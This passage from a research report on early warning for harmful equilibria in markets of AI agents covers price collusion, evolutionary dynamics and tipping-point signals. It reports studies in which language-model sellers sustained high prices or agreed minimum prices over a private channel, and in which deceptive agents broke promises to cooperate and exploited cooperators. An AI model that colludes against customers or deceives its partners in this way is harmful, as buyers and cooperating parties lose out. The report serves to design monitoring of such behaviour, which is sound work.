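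| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals, data or type of algorithm reduced prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Prices fell sharply when there were more than three sellers, though that may not hold for other models. If Lee's four Claude sellers all charged the same price, an index of 79% would mean a price at least a third above the competitive level. A rule that ignored markets with four or more sellers would miss such cases.

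The software around a model can affect prices as much as the model itself. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of identical goods, a setting where most standard learning algorithms eventually compete prices down close to cost. Language-model agents that saw their rival's past prices and set a new price every round could sustain high prices against each other. Agents that saw summaries and updated their probabilities of charging each price every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. An audit of only the model and prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

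People who tune their agents for profit may increase collusion without intending to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that repeatedly revising prompts to raise profit made tacit collusion more stable, and that the revised prompts also worked in markets they had not been tuned for. If sellers copy profitable prompts from one another, this collusion could spread through selection.

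Agents that can communicate may openly agree on prices within a few rounds. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes pricing games among three to eight Claude agents. Each agent had the same wholesale cost and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on minimum prices.

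Although the agents had no direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but identical prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum price. Sellers with the same costs and similar products would also match prices under strong competition. Knowing how far the prices were above cost would help distinguish the two, but Anthropic did not report this.

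### A list of harmful states

For each state a market could settle into, a monitor could list the price relative to cost and to the competitive price, the share of potential customers who buy nothing, and the sellers' profits, each with a range of uncertainty. In the pricing market, all-Hold would count as harmful. All-Undercut could also be harmful if prices fell too low for sellers to maintain a service that buyers need.

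The list should include repeating patterns as well as steady states. In some markets that Bichler and colleagues studied, one agent set a high price and its rival stayed just below it. The first agent periodically cut its price to win customers, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but they could stay above cost throughout. A monitor that looked only for stable prices would miss this pattern.

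Coordination should not be on the list in its own right. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents with no other way to coordinate flooded a shared job queue, making 2.4 million requests in one run and getting only 117 jobs accepted. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents can agree on protocols might help. In the pricing game, however, a private channel helped agents agree on minimum prices at customers' expense. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* calls achieving cooperation while avoiding collusion and conflict a difficult balance. One useful test is whether people outside an agreement lose from it.

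An equilibrium can harm customers and still be legal. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that US law has long relied on banning secret deals to keep prices fair, but learning algorithms can raise prices without such deals. Courts have generally tolerated high prices without an agreement because they saw no workable way to order sellers to ignore one another's prices. Schwartz (2026) argues in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* that current antitrust law does not fully address the risks from such algorithms.

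Carissimo and colleagues propose a different legal test, based on whether each seller's algorithm is a best response to its rivals'. The equilibria that Luo and colleagues found would pass, because no seller could gain by switching to another available meta-strategy, even though the index was between 50% and 70%. But the same equilibria could fail a quick check of price patterns that Carissimo and colleagues also propose, in which steady high prices count as a sign of coordinated design. The verdict would depend on which algorithms the investigator considered available to the sellers.

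Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers regardless of the reasoning that produced them. High prices are a better basis for a warning than intent, because a monitor can estimate prices and lost sales without proving why sellers set those prices. Punishing a particular seller, however, requires evidence about its conduct.

A monitor can estimate how much each group gains or loses, but people must decide how much a loss to buyers should count against a gain to sellers, and how high the index must rise before someone intervenes. A platform that supplies pricing programs to its own sellers has a conflict of interest, as Carissimo and colleagues point out, because it could tune the programs together to raise joint profits. It would be safer if legislators or a competition authority set the criteria in public, after hearing from both buyers and sellers, and the platform provided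 the data.

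## Predicting where the mix is heading: evolutionary dynamics

A market that could settle into a harmful state may currently be moving away from it. The sixth claim in the case for early warning is that a dynamic, a model of how agents change their strategies, shows which way the mix is moving. The model uses the current mix and the payoffs to calculate how fast each strategy's share grows or shrinks.

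### The replicator equation

The best-known dynamic comes from biology. Suppose N(i) agents use strategy i, and their number grows at a rate equal to their payoff f(i). The whole population then grows at the average payoff, f̄. Strategy i's share of the population, x(i), grows at the difference between the two rates:

dx(i)/dt = x(i) × (f(i) − f̄).

This is the replicator equation. In the Hold and Undercut market, Hold earns 1 + 4x when its share is x, and Undercut earns 2 + 2x. Hold's lead over the average is (1 − x) times its lead over Undercut, which is 2x − 1, so

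dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

Hold's share shrinks at 40%, where the rate is −0.048, and grows at 60%, where the rate is +0.048. The rate is zero at 0%, 50% and 100%, which are the market's three equilibria.

The same equation applies when pricing programs spread by copying instead of reproduction. Suppose each seller reviews its program once a month on average, looks at one other seller at random and, if that seller's program earns more, copies it with a probability of k times the difference in earnings. A seller can switch only when it looks at a seller using the other program, and the chance of that is proportional to x(1 − x). Hold's share therefore changes by k × x(1 − x)(2x − 1) a month, and k affects only the speed of the change.

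Solving the equation gives the time it takes to move between any two shares on the same side of the threshold. With k = 0.2, Hold takes about 19 months to go from 60% to 90%. Starting from 51%, it takes 42 months to reach 90%, including 23 to reach 60%. A monitor has the most time to act when the market is near the threshold, but the share then moves only about 0.1 percentage points a month, which is hard to detect.

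Sellers may also find the difference in earnings hard to detect. If payoffs from single encounters have a standard deviation of 2, a comparison needs about 800 encounters with each program before Hold's lead of 0.2 at 60% exceeds two standard errors. At 51%, where the lead is 0.02, it needs about 80,000. Real sellers would often copy the wrong program, and the replicator equation does not include these mistakes.

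### Chance, selection strength and mutation

Models of finite populations include such mistakes. In the Moran process, one agent at a time copies itself, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces a random member of the population. The process fits cases where developers duplicate their most profitable agents while other agents shut down for unrelated reasons. Without mutation, one strategy always takes over eventually. If all strategies earn the same, each one's chance of taking over equals its starting share of the population.

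Under the Fermi rule, which α-Rank also uses, a user compares payoffs with a random peer and is more likely to copy the peer's strategy if the peer earns more. The rule suits users who have a rough idea of how satisfied others are and sometimes switch to something worse. The selection strength, written β here instead of α, reflects how much payoffs influence the decision relative to habit, brand or misjudgement.

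The table gives the chance that a market that starts with 60% of sellers on Hold ends with every seller on Hold, if sellers apply the Fermi rule one at a time.

| Number of sellers | Weak selection (β = 0.1) | Stronger selection (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% | 57% |
| 200 | 72% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 92% | Over 99.99% |

The replicator equation predicts all-Hold in every case. That forecast is reliable for 1,000 sellers who respond clearly to payoffs, but for 20 sellers it is right only slightly more than half the time. Sellers in small markets also face a slightly higher threshold, because a Hold seller can't meet itself and so has one fewer Hold rival than an Undercut seller.

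Mutation covers every change that has nothing to do with payoffs, such as a user who tries a new model out of curiosity. It also brings in strategies that nobody uses yet, which pure copying never does. If sellers switch programs at random at a rate of μ per unit of time, the equation for Hold's share becomes

dx/dt = (2x − 1)(x(1 − x) − μ).

With k = 0.2 as before, if 1.8% of sellers switch at random each month, the two stable states move from 0% and 100% Hold to 10% and 90%. A steady 10% of sellers on Hold therefore does not show that Hold earns as much as Undercut. If more than 5% of sellers switched at random each month, payoffs would drive too little of the switching to maintain the two stable states and the tipping point between them, and the market would settle at 50% Hold.

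### Selection in large anonymous groups

Willis and colleagues applied the Fermi rule to their 512 simulated users. In each generation, users played four 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64, and each then compared payoffs with one random peer. A user who copied a peer adopted that peer's model and selfish or collective instruction. The user then drew a new program from the 512 that the model had written for that instruction, rather than copying the peer's, since people rarely know exactly what strategy someone else's assistant follows. Each user's model and instruction also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size.

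The main setting was β = 1 with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, which makes selection gentle. A user copies a peer who earned 0.1 more 52.5% of the time, and one who earned 0.1 less 47.5% of the time. But a choice that kept earning 0.1 more would spread from 10% to 90% of users in about 90 generations, a small fraction of each run.

Besides the Public Goods Game, they used two other dilemmas. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and those who don't contribute keep an extra unit. In the Common Pool Resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, but if everyone harvests heavily in a single round, they destroy it permanently. The table shows welfare over the last 100 generations, on the scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

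| Game | Group size | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 4 | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| Collective Risk | 4 | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Common Pool Resource | 4 | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Public Goods | 64 | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| Collective Risk | 64 | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Common Pool Resource | 64 | 24% | 15% | 8% |

Large groups did badly at every selection strength. The 23% for the Collective Risk Dilemma is higher than the 4% for the Public Goods Game because of how the scale works. The worst total in the Collective Risk Dilemma occurs when the group falls one contributor short, because many players then contribute for nothing. If nobody in a group of 64 contributes, welfare is 24%, so the simulated populations did no better than that.

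Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only such users. Those groups earn a lot, and others copy their members. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 billion billion, so users with the collective instruction almost always share their gains with selfish ones.

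In the Common Pool Resource game with groups of four, raising β from 1 to 4 cut the share of collective users from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. The population had moved to Gemini, whose selfish programs manage the resource well in small groups. Tracking only the instructions would have suggested that cooperation was collapsing, even though users were becoming better off.

### Partners who can retaliate

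The outlook is different when agents meet the same partner repeatedly. Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four social dilemmas, with three repetitions of each match-up. They then simulated 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of each model, to represent users moving to models that earn more. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

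| Arrangement | Average payoff in the equal mix | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no help | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Selection favors the strategies that earn the most, and the arrangement determines which ones do. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns 2 a round if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 3 for defecting against a cooperator. A repeated game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, cooperating earns an average total of 10, and defecting from the start earns 7. In a single-round game, defecting always earns more, and GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often, lost its share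 of the population.

Repetition was much less effective when partners changed. When agents met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, the average payoff in the equal mix was 0.321. It fell to 0.227 when they could also see the records of earlier partners. The researchers could not simulate selection for these arrangements, but the comparison suggests that being able to retaliate against a particular partner matters more than the number of rounds.

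The replicator simulations also show why a model's current success is a poor forecast of its future success. In a public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common. As the mix changed, its payoff fell to second-lowest, and its share of the population eventually shrank.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found that cooperation usually survives selection when agents play in pairs, and noted an apparent conflict with Willis and colleagues' results. Four models each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma in each of three prompting styles. The strategies played 1,000-round matches, and their payoffs set their fitness in a 12-agent Moran process, repeated 500 times for each condition. Starting from four agents of each type, the cooperative type won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model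 and prompt, and the neutral type narrowly won the other two.

The payoffs explain this result. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, an aggressive agent averaged 1.00 a round against aggressive opponents and 1.89 against cooperative ones. A cooperative agent averaged 1.89 against aggressive opponents and 2.98 against cooperative ones. The cooperative type did better against both because its strategies retaliated over the long match. The choice between whole strategies was therefore no longer a dilemma.

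When eight of the 12 agents started as aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the combination. Chance alone would produce 67%, the starting share, and only three of the 12 combinations exceeded that. Without the random errors, all 12 fell below 67%, the lowest at 12%. The errors therefore mostly removed the advantage of cooperation without giving aggression one. A population dominated by aggressive agents is still likely to stay that way under these conditions.

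Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the copying process or the population size explains the difference from the larger study. Group size and anonymity seem more likely causes. Agents in Willis and colleagues' games saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't punish one defector without also hurting the cooperators. Groups of four did far better than groups of 64 under the same copying rule and population size of 512.

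### Deceptive agents

Whether deception spreads can depend on the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave the model Kimi-K2 one of three aims: to maximise its payoff without exploiting others, to use deception where it helped, or simply to maximise its payoff. The agents wrote programs to play for them and could read their opponent's previous program before writing their next one. The researchers put the average payoffs in a three-by-three table and applied the replicator equation.

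In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the starting mix determined the outcome. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can cost their opponent points by taking certain coins, every starting mix led to plain payoff maximisers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because rules like tit-for-tat are simple to write. In the Coin Game, a defence against a player who takes those coins also has to account for positions and movement.

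In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested whether communication helps by running 30-round games between neutral, benevolent and deceptive versions of the model Gemma 3 12B, with a 10% chance that any move would be reversed. The payoffs were uncertain because each pairing played only 15 games with messages and 15 without. To account for this, the researchers resampled the games 2,000 times and solved the replicator equation for each resulting payoff table. This gives each forecast a probability, which a monitor could also report.

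In the Prisoner's Dilemma without messages, an all-deceptive population was stable in 26% of the resampled tables. With messages, selection eliminated the deceptive agents, and an all-benevolent population was stable in 70%. Honest agents used messages to explain accidental defections and return to cooperation. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating with them.

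In a four-player game about a shared resource, messages helped a deceptive agent. Players could harvest apples or clean up pollution that would otherwise stop the apples from growing. When one deceiver played with three benevolent agents, messages raised its earnings from 3.76 to 7.13 a round and lowered each benevolent agent's from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceiver often promised to clean and then harvested, and the others kept cleaning because they couldn't exclude it from the harvest. The researchers did not simulate selection in this game, but users who copied high earners would probably have copied the deceiver, since three benevolent agents earned only 2.39 each when the fourth player was neutral.

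These experiments suggest that, before forecasting where the mix is heading, a monitor should check how many agents share each interaction, whether they meet again, and whether they can withhold benefits from one defector. "Selection favours selfish agents" is a fair summary for a large anonymous service, but not for a market of repeat customers with enforceable contracts.

### When the copying rule changes the destination

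When sellers can choose only Hold or Undercut, any rule that moves them towards the better-paid program shifts the mix in the same direction. With a third program, different rules can shift it in different directions. Suppose some sellers adopt Reset, which draws rivals' prices upwards, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival runs Hold | Rival runs Undercut | Rival runs Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
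| Hold | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Undercut | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Reset | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The market starts with 60% of sellers on Hold, 39% on Undercut and 1% on Reset. Reset earns the most (3.7), followed by Hold (3.4) and Undercut (3.2). Under the replicator equation, Reset spreads slowly because few sellers use it, so others have few chances to copy it. Meanwhile, Hold displaces Undercut, and Reset needs Undercut sellers to earn more than Hold. Reset peaks at about 2% of sellers and dies out, leaving every seller on Hold.

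Now suppose sellers ask a language model which program would earn the most against the current mix, and follow its advice. Every seller who asks switches to Reset, which remains the best choice as it spreads, and the market ends at all-Reset. The payoffs and the starting mix are the same in both cases, so a monitor also needs records of how users choose, especially if AI advice is replacing imitation. Under some rules close to imitation, a strategy can survive indefinitely even though another always earns more.

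Experimenters also choose different rules. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, 24 agents reproduced over five phases in proportion to the square of their relative score. A strategy scoring 20% above average therefore grew by 44% before rounding, instead of the 20% the ordinary rule would give. The researchers did this to speed up the process, so the number of phases a strategy took to disappear is weak evidence of how long that would take among real users.

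Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three models in which the mix changes in steps: biological selection, copying in pairs, and a standard learning algorithm called exponential weights. All three approach the replicator equation as the steps become very small. With larger steps, they can behave in drastically different ways, even in simple symmetric games with two strategies.

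Suppose users choose between two servers, and each server's payoff is the share of users on the other one, so the less crowded server is better. The replicator equation always leads to an even split. Exponential weights multiply the odds of choosing server A by e^(η(1 − 2x)) each period, where x is A's share and η sets the step size. With η = 1, a starting share of 60% goes to 55%, 53% and 51%. With η = 10, it goes to 17%, 99% and 1%, and then keeps swinging between the extremes. Copying in pairs can't overshoot like this, because only users who happen to meet someone on the better server can switch. The risk of overshooting is greatest when many agents react to the same information at the same moment.

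### Cycles, chaos and an impossibility theorem

Some populations never settle, even under the replicator equation. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a population that starts with 50% Rock and 25% each of Paper and Scissors cycles forever. Each strategy's share rises to 50% and falls to about 19% in turn. An observer who saw Paper growing and predicted that it would take over would be wrong. If a loss subtracts slightly more than a win adds, the cycles widen, and each strategy in turn comes close to dying out.

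In chaotic systems, tiny differences in the starting mix lead to very different paths, so small errors in counting strategies eventually ruin a forecast. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier proofs that the replicator dynamics can produce chaos even in two-player games, and numerical studies suggesting that chaos is typical of complicated games.

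Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that in some games, no dynamic leads every starting mix to a Nash equilibrium. Their proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. If every starting mix flowed to that loop, the whole space of mixes would have to shrink continuously onto it, which is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space doesn't. Under any dynamic for this game, some players must therefore cycle, settle somewhere that is not an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium they had reached.

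That game is degenerate because it depends on exact ties between payoffs, which are rare in practice. For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues show that converging dynamics exist, but their method for constructing one takes exponential time unless finding Nash equilibria is easy. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that this difficulty is unavoidable for any dynamic that works in every game. The 2023 paper also extends the impossibility to approximate equilibria with a regret of up to about 0.09, when payoffs run from 0 to 1. That result does not depend on exact ties and holds for a range of similar games.

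The theorem covers dynamics without chance or memory, in which the current mix alone determines the next one. Some random procedures reach approximate equilibria almost certainly. The theorem also doesn't rule out a forecast for a particular market. Hold and Undercut, for example, converge under the replicator equation from any starting share. But the theorem does mean that a solver's list of equilibria may not include every place where a population can end up. A monitor can simulate the dynamic from the current mix and many nearby ones to see whether the paths lead to one state, split between several, or keep circling.

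### Shares measured in wealth

In financial markets, the share of wealth behind a strategy often matters more than the number of traders using it. J. Doyne Farmer's *Market force, ecology and evolution* introduced the idea of treating trading strategies as species and their capital as population size. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) developed this idea with a simulated market for one stock and one bond. In the simulation, value investors buy the stock when its price is below their estimate of its value, trend followers buy when its price has been rising, and noise traders trade mostly at random.

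Each strategy's wealth W changes with its return r:

new W = (1 + f × r) × old W.

When f = 1, traders reinvest their profits. When f is higher, outside investors also move money into successful strategies. A strategy's share of wealth grows when its return is above the market average, as in the replicator equation, but traders don't have to copy each other. A monitor that counted traders would show no change while one strategy came to control most of the money.

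Returns depended strongly on the mix. Value investors and trend followers each earned less as their own wealth grew, because more money was invested in the same opportunities. Averaged over many runs, most starting mixes moved towards a state with about 43% of wealth in noise trading, 34% in value investing and 23% in trend following. In that state, all three strategies earned about 2% a year.

The equation for the average direction was correct but almost useless for predicting what a single market would do, because luck in trading overwhelmed the differences in expected return. After 200 simulated years, wealth shares in individual runs were often more than 20% away from the equilibrium. A formula in the paper shows why, using the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average annual return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Detecting a lead of ΔS in this ratio at s standard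 deviations takes about (s/ΔS)² years, so confirming a lead of 0.1 at two standard deviations takes about 400 years.

The mix still explained a lot about the market's current condition. In one simulated 200-year run, the three wealth shares accounted for 79% of the variation in price volatility and 33% of the variation in how far prices strayed from the stock's value. The most volatile periods came when value investors had suddenly lost wealth while trend followers were rich. Scholl and colleagues fitted and tested these relationships on the same run, so the figures may overstate how much the mix explains. The results still suggest that a monitor could recognise a fragile mix, even if it couldn't forecast when the market would enter or leave it.

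### Checks against real populations

None of the language-model experiments described above compared a predicted path with the later behaviour of a real population of agents. They all simulated selection from laboratory payoffs, and the market for arithmetic answers was also a simulation. The petrol and online-shop studies used real prices, but they measured changes that had already happened.

Even in financial markets, which have had decades longer to provide a test, Scholl and colleagues could point to only a few empirical studies of market ecology. Such studies need data on who traded with whom, which researchers rarely get. Regulators potentially have access to the balance sheets of everyone in the markets they oversee, so they could track the wealth behind each strategy. A platform that hosts AI agents might be able to do the same, since it may already record every transaction and account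 balance.

Such a platform could test the sixth claim fairly easily. It would estimate payoffs from one month's data, record a prediction of whether Hold will gain or lose share in each of 20 separate local markets, and check the predictions a month later. Guessing would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. The predictions should also beat the simple rule that last month's direction continues, because a rising share often keeps rising for reasons unrelated to payoffs. Markets close to a threshold or in the middle of a cycle would be the most informative, since the simple rule fails when the direction changes.

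## Warning signals before a tipping point

A population in a stable state may change little until it reaches a tipping point, so forecasting its direction gives little warning. The seventh claim in the case for early warning is that signals of an approaching tipping point are reliable and come early enough to be useful. If a payoff table is available, a monitor can measure how far the current mix is from the threshold. Otherwise, it can look for statistical signs in the record of the mix: slower recovery from disturbances, larger fluctuations, and a closer resemblance between each observation and the one before it.

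### Distance to the threshold

In the Hold and Undercut market, the low-price state is safe for buyers as long as Hold's share stays below 50%. If 10% of sellers run Hold, the distance to the threshold is 40 percentage points. This distance can shrink because more sellers adopt Hold or because a change in payoffs lowers the threshold. An error in the payoff table makes the calculated threshold wrong.

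The threshold may not be predictable from payoffs alone, even when they are known exactly. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language-model agents play a naming game. Two agents drawn at random each chose a name, gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few interactions. When the only names were Q and M, agents with no memory showed no significant preference, but populations of every model settled on M more often than on Q. The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one name and introduced committed agents that always used the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn the convention.

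| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure. The payoffs treat the two names identically, so a threshold calculated from payoffs alone would be 50% for both names and all four models. Committed agents never switch, so a smaller share of them can tip a population than would be needed with ordinary adopters, but that can't explain the differences between names. Those differences come from how each model responds to its recent history. For most of the models, a flip had to happen within 30 rounds, so smaller groups might have succeeded with more time.

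In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that Andreoni and colleagues (2021) could predict where a tipping point would occur in controlled experiments from measurable features of the population. This is encouraging for human groups, but different features may matter for language models.

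The threshold also depends on which agents adopt the new convention. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested networks of 10,000 agents that reproduced the choices of four language models. On the most uneven network, most agents had only a few contacts, while a few hubs had dozens. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. For most models, networked populations were also easier to tip than populations in which any agent could meet any other. If 5% of agents have adopted a new convention, the population could therefore be safe or already tipping, depending on where those agents are in the network.

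Both studies found thresholds by pushing simulated populations past them. An operator couldn't do that to a live market, but could try it on copies of the agents in a test environment.

### Critical slowing down

The statistical warning signs come from critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to return to a stable state after a disturbance as that state becomes less stable. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) illustrates this with a ball in a well. As the well flattens, the ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom after each push.

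The pricing market shows where the slowing comes from. Let c be the payoff to each of two Undercut sellers, which starts at 2 and falls as price wars become fiercer. When Hold's share is x, its lead over Undercut is

5x + (1 − x) − 4x − c(1 − x) = cx − (c − 1).

The lead is zero at x = 1 − 1/c, which is the tipping point. By the replicator equation, Hold's share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(cx − (c − 1)).

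When x is close to zero, this is approximately −(c − 1)x, so a small group of Hold sellers shrinks exponentially at rate c − 1. As c falls towards 1, this recovery rate and the threshold both fall towards zero. At c = 1, all-Undercut loses its stability. This is a bifurcation, a point where a gradual change in conditions alters which states are stable.

In a real market, some sellers always try Hold for reasons of their own, so its share fluctuates around a low level. Suppose these random disturbances add σ² to the variance of the share in each unit of time. Recovery at rate r shrinks every deviation, which removes 2r times the current variance in the same unit. The two effects balance when the variance is

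σ² / (2r).

The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between the share at one time and the share one time unit later. It equals e^(−r), the fraction of a deviation that remains after one unit.

| | c = 2 | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 1 | 0.2 |
| Threshold | 50% Hold | 17% Hold |
| Time for a small disturbance to halve | 0.7 units | 3.5 units |
| Variance, relative to its starting value | 1 | 5 |
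| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.37 | 0.82 |

The fivefold rise in variance assumes that the disturbances stay the same size. If sellers keep trying Hold at a low, steady rate, slower recovery also raises Hold's average share. A rate that kept the share at 0.2% when c was 2 would keep it at about 1% when c was 1.2. Random copying then causes larger disturbances, so the variance would rise more than fivefold. An ordinary count of strategies might therefore reveal the loss of stability as clearly as the more elaborate statistics.

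Measuring these changes requires a long record. At the copying rate used earlier to predict the market's path, one unit of time is five months. With one observation per unit, 20 before the change and 20 after it, the standard errors of the two autocorrelations are roughly 0.21 and 0.13. Even after more than 16 years of data, the rise from 0.37 to 0.82 would be slightly less than two standard errors of the difference. Monthly counts would help only slightly, because the share changes so little from month to month. If AI agents reviewed their programs daily instead of monthly, collecting the same evidence would take less than seven months, but the market would also tip faster. For the comparison to be valid, payoffs would also have to stay nearly constant within each half of the record.

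Deliberately disturbing the market could give a clearer answer. A platform could pay 2% of sellers to run Hold for a while, stop the payments, and time how long the extra share takes to halve. At the monthly copying rate, halving would take about four months when c is 2 and about 19 months when c is 1.2. The test needs a large market so that chance doesn't obscure the result. It becomes dangerous if the threshold has fallen to about 2%.

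### When distance and recovery disagree

Slower recovery and a lower threshold went together in this example because only c changed. Other changes separate them.

| Change | Recovery rate near all-Undercut | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Two Undercut sellers earn 1.2 each instead of 2 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Two Hold sellers earn 9 each instead of 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Sellers review their programs one fifth as often | 0.2 | 50% |

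Raising the payoff two Hold sellers get when they meet brings the threshold much closer without slowing recovery at all. A few Hold sellers in a market of undercutters rarely meet each other, so this payoff hardly affects how quickly they abandon Hold. The danger would show up in an accurate payoff table but not in statistical warning signs.

If sellers review their programs less often, every statistical sign rises as if the market were close to tipping, but the threshold stays at 50%. The market can also lose stability without recovering more slowly. If AI assistants made sellers compare programs five times as often while c fell from 2 to 1.2, recovery would be as fast as before. Records of how often users review their choices would help to interpret any change in recovery, and platforms may find them easier to collect than data on payoffs.

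### Tests in living and simulated populations

Critical slowing down occurs in living populations. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews experiments in which yeast and cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as researchers pushed them towards collapse. In a larger experiment, researchers introduced a predator into a lake and observed warning signals before its food web changed, using a neighbouring lake for comparison. In these cases, the researchers had good reason to expect a threshold and had replicates or controls. Evidence from a less controlled setting is weaker. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that slowing in hive temperature did not give beekeepers usable notice of colony collapse.

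In *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2018) looked for the same signs in a changing mix of strategies. They simulated a network of 100 agents. A cooperator gave up some of its own payoff to give each neighbour three times that amount, while a cheater gave nothing. At each step, a newcomer replaced a random agent. The newcomer chose a role model, favouring agents with higher payoffs, then copied its strategy and linked to some of its neighbours.

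The researchers raised the probability of linking to each neighbour from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. At every step and for each strength of selection, they introduced a single cheater into an all-cooperator network 20,000 times and waited until the cheaters died out or took over. Cooperation survived over a wide range of linking probabilities and then collapsed abruptly. It was also hard to restore, because a single cooperator introduced among cheaters often failed to spread even under favourable conditions.

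Recovery from invasions by cheaters slowed before the collapse, which the researchers defined as the point where half of the invasions succeeded. They measured recovery by the return rate, which is one divided by the time taken to eliminate the cheaters. They set the rate to zero when an invasion succeeded, so part of the fall in the median rate near the threshold may reflect successful invasions rather than slower recovery. They also tracked the largest number of cheaters during each invasion, the average number of links per agent, and the ratio of cooperator-cooperator links to cooperator-cheater links.

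These indicators were tested with receiver operating characteristic curves, which show what share of real dangers a signal detects at each rate of false alarms. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for guessing. Under strong selection, the indicators were fairly accurate. Under weak selection, all of them were poor until the data covered more than about 80% of the way to the collapse, and the average number of links was misleading. The ratio of links was generally the most accurate indicator under weak selection, but it requires knowing who deals with whom and who cheats.

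Weak selection is a realistic assumption when users stay with a familiar model out of habit, so the signals may come late in markets where people are least willing to switch. Each median in the study also summarised 20,000 invasions of the same kind of network, while a live market provides far fewer, under changing conditions.

### Escapes from saddle points

A state can recover quickly from every disturbance observed so far and still be unstable against one that hasn't occurred yet. Mathematicians call a state that is stable in some directions and unstable in others a saddle point. Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2018), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, give the example of a population that has never been exposed to a particular disease. Nothing happens until someone brings in the pathogen, and even then cases may stay rare for a long time before a sudden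 outbreak. Kuehn and colleagues argue that saddle points become more common as the number of variables grows, because a state that can be disturbed in many directions is unlikely to be stable in all of them.

The invented program Reset creates a saddle point in the pricing market. When c is 2, an all-Undercut market recovers quickly from sellers who try Hold, and no statistic computed from those recoveries shows a warning signal. But Reset earns 0.5 more than Undercut in such a market, so it spreads once a few sellers adopt it.

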